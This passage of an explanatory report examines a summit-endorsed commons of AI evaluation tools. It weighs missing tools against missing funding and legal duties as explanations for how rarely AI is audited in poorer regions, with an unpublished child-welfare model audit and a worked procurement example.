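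This design resembles the way Inspect Evals now lists new tests. It is cheap and makes it easy for governments to join. But links go out of date, and a central office with few staff can't repair a faulty test that somebody else maintains.

It is unclear how many countries endorsed the framework. The declaration has 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. CPPR reports that the Commons was endorsed by UNICEF and 22 countries, including Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and the UK, but not the US.

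The count of 22 may belong to a different document, the Guidance Note on AI Governance. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list, has separate entries for the Guidance Note and the Commons framework, which the same working group wrote. Kulkarni (2026), in *From Dialogue to Deployment*, gives 22 countries for the Guidance Note and no number for the framework. The two are easy to confuse because the declaration refers to the Commons and "its voluntary guidance note". CPPR names Nigeria and UNICEF, neither of which endorsed the declaration, so it probably used a different list, but that could have been the list for the Guidance Note. The count of 22 is therefore reasonably secure for the Guidance Note but unconfirmed for the Commons.

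### What existed by late 2026

Singh and Ravindran (2026) discussed the project's progress in June in *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, chaired the working group that designed the Commons. He said the Commons had not received enough money to develop anything itself, so at first it would collect other people's work and make it easier to find. He hoped the collection would reveal gaps and that research money would follow. His colleagues had begun gathering material, and he expected an announcement "soon".

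The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, already has a similar catalogue. At the summit, the OECD and partners including Mozilla, Mistral AI and the UK AI Security Institute invited people to submit open-source tools for testing and monitoring AI by 31 March. The tools the OECD selected would feature in its catalogue and help to shape the Commons. The co-chairs of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that works through the OECD, backed the same plan in the OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting Co-Chairs Summary Statement 2026* (2026).

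The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* was still growing in August 2026. New entries included the Australian Government's own AI platform and an open-source toolkit that helps developers record their risk tests before they release a model. With such a mix, a visitor looking for a particular test has to sort through other kinds of entries. Users can describe how a tool worked for them, which would be more useful to a ministry than the maker's description.

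The OECD decides which submissions to feature in its catalogue, but neither the declaration nor CPPR's account of the framework specifies who will choose tools for the Commons or what standard they must meet. This matters because if a ministry runs a bias test that doesn't cover the main local form of discrimination, a good result will falsely reassure it.

A sister project, the Global AI Impact Commons, opened much faster. It collects examples of successful AI use, and according to an interview Swissnex published the month after the summit, it was already live with more than 80 cases from 30 countries. Success stories are easier to collect than tests because the people who run a project are usually glad to describe it. Basu (2026) argues in *What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us* that such collections should also publish criticism of the projects they list.

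Basu describes the Commons as one of a series of Indian proposals, including a repository of digital public services and a portal for cooperation on cybersecurity. He thinks India favours repositories because they let it help poorer countries without taking sides between the major powers, but he judges their results so far to be modest. He also warns that listing a good practice does not fund its adoption.

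### How far missing tools explain the lack of testing

Ravindran said safe AI is hard to build in poorer countries because people don't yet understand well what safety requires there and lack datasets, benchmarks and other tools for testing it.

He is right about some kinds of test. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, Dias's report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, draws on interviews with 20 people who test or audit AI in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia. One of her examples is BBQ, a well-known test of social bias in language models. It covers race, gender, religion and several other categories but leaves out caste, a common basis of discrimination in India. To adapt it, Indian evaluators had to review the questions by hand, have people check that they made sense locally, translate them into seven languages, check the translations and devise new measures. If the adapted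 test were shared, the next team could skip most of that work.

But Dias also found obstacles that a repository can't remove. Evaluators need time and trained staff, as well as the computing power and model access that African research teams struggled to afford. Regulation is often missing, companies gain little commercially from being tested, and some governments fear a diplomatic backlash.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, go further and argue that the main problem is that nobody has to pay for audits or submit to them. They found fewer than twenty outside audits and assessments published in a decade on AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. In Latin America alone, researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms. Eticas, which published the paper, sells audits, so it would benefit if funders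 required more of them.

The count depends on what qualifies. The paper describes six published works that it treats as audits, three of which tested commercial face or speech recognition. A Chilean university group has published summaries of more than a dozen assessments, and Eticas has carried out thirteen lighter ones in Africa and Asia. Counting each of these separately would bring the total above thirty. The paper reports no published audit in Sub-Saharan Africa, but *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (2024) examined how YouTube's search handled COVID-19 misinformation in South Africa. If tests of commercial face recognition count, it seems that a test of a commercial search engine should too. Still, even thirty or forty evaluations would be very few for regions where most of the world's people live.

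### An audit that tools made possible and nobody published

The best evidence against the explanation that tools are missing is an audit that Eticas completed in 2020. A Latin American government was using a model to rank 3.9 million children by risk, so that local offices knew which families to look at first. Eticas analysed the model with Aequitas, a free toolkit that compares a model's results across groups.

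The developers had reported an "area under the curve" of 0.94. This means that if you pick at random one child whom the authorities later separated from their family and one whom they did not, the model gives the first a higher score 94% of the time. But at the threshold that triggered alerts, the model detected only 73% of the separated children.

The published figures allow a rough calculation for the whole population. About 3 children in 1,000 were separated, or 11,700 in all. The system flagged the 5% with the highest scores, which would be 195,000 children. It would catch about 8,500 of the separated children and miss about 3,200, and only one flagged child in 23 would be among those separated. The 0.94 is misleading because it doesn't measure how many of a caseworker's alerts will be false. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say it is inflated by the rarity of separations, which is not quite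 right, because this measure doesn't depend on how common the event is.

Eticas also found that the developers had chosen to predict separation because it was the easiest outcome to predict, although many children suffer serious abuse without being separated. Indigenous children got higher scores than others even though the model did not use indigenous status. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although the developers had left that age group out of its training and testing.

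Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't know whether the government fixed anything, and they still can't name the country in their paper. The audit had a suitable free tool, skilled staff, money and access to the data, but the public learned nothing from it for six years.

### Funding and legal duties

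Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that the gap is "a funding problem", because people will learn to audit if somebody pays for audits. All of their projects happened because a development bank, an aid agency or a UN body chose to pay for them. Such funding is rare. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028 but sets aside less than 0.5% for oversight and governance. They know of no major funder of AI in these regions that makes independent evaluation a binding condition of its money.

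Yet several of their cases suggest that legal power matters more than funding:

- The child-welfare audit had a funder's backing, but nobody had a duty to publish it.
- Amnesty International, which is well resourced, tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's records for welfare. It could not finish because it was denied access.
- In Buenos Aires, civil-society groups sued over a facial recognition system that the city could lawfully use only to find fugitives. Court-ordered experts discovered searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the court declared the system unconstitutional.

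The paper's historical examples also involve obligations. It credits American securities law of the 1930s with creating the modern financial-audit industry. When medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials before publication, registrations on the main American site tripled within two years.

A legal duty can still fail if it is badly designed or nobody enforces it. New York City requires employers to commission yearly bias audits of their hiring software, but the paper cites a finding that fewer than 5% of covered employers had published one.

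The paper is less consistent about government capacity. Its summary denies that capacity is the root of the problem, but a later section calls state capacity "the binding constraint". The two statements are compatible if the first is about auditors and the second about the institutions that must act on their findings. With funding, auditors can be trained fairly quickly, but it takes longer to build an agency that can, in one of the paper's examples, get a landslide warning to a village.

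Funding conditions can create duties without waiting for a legislature. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to require independent evaluation, include its cost in the project's budget and secure the right to publish the results before anyone knows what they are. This could work quickly, since a few institutions pay for much of the AI in these regions. But it would give foreign funders more influence over public services, and it would not reach systems that governments or companies buy with their own money.

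More funding can also increase the need for shared tools. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership that includes grants and credits for using Anthropic's models in health, education and other programmes. Galdon Clavell and Magaard worry that many services will come to depend on one company's model and on that company's own benchmarks. A public collection of tests that work on any model would help those services check the model and compare it with alternatives. Kulkarni reports that thirteen AI companies promised at the summit to strengthen testing in more languages and to work with local groups on datasets and benchmarks. If they keep that promise, the Commons would be an obvious place to publish the results.

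### A ministry buys a benefits-screening system

Suppose a ministry wants software that decides which families qualify for a cash benefit. The numbers here are invented. Of 100,000 families who apply, 10,000 qualify. The supplier advertises 95% accuracy, but software that rejected everyone would be 90% accurate. The supplier's software makes 5,000 mistakes, accepting 1,000 families who don't qualify and rejecting 4,000 who do.

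| Families who qualify | Number | Wrongly rejected | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers of the main language | 8,000 | 2,600 | 32.5% |
| Speakers of a minority language | 2,000 | 1,400 | 70% |
| All | 10,000 | 4,000 | 40% |

A toolkit like Aequitas can produce such a table in minutes once it has the data, and a good guide would tell the ministry to ask for one. The Commons could provide both, so that an official who had never bought AI before would know that "95% accurate" is not enough information.

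Getting the data is harder. The ministry's records show which families officials accepted in the past, but some of those decisions were wrong. To find out who qualifies, the ministry could visit a random sample of 4,000 applicants. It should find about 400 qualifying families, including 80 who speak the minority language. The rejection rate for those 80 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, precise enough to reveal a gap this large. At $20 a visit, the survey would cost $80,000, and free software would not reduce that.

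| What the ministry needs | Whether the Commons could supply it |
|---|---|
| Software to compare errors between groups | Yes |
| Questions to put to the supplier | Yes |
| Tests for a chatbot in local languages | Only if somebody has written them |
| Reliable records of who qualifies | No, the ministry has to collect them |
| The system's decisions, and a right to retest it after updates | No, the contract has to secure them |
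| Staff to run the tests and hear appeals | No, though it could offer training material |
| A duty to publish the results | No, this takes a law, a contract or a funder's condition |

The ministry has the most bargaining power before it signs. It can refuse to buy unless the supplier hands over the necessary data, allows independent tests and accepts that the results will be public. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recommend using government purchasing this way, which doesn't require a new AI law. A small country may have little influence over a large foreign supplier, but several countries could agree to demand the same terms.

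The Commons could make that easier by collecting template contract clauses along with the software. Lawyers in one country could adapt a clause that has worked in another, and the secretariat could publish the clauses without a development budget. A ministry that does not want to know about its mistakes could still leave the clauses out of its contracts. Outsiders would then need a court, a parliament or a funder to obtain the data for them.
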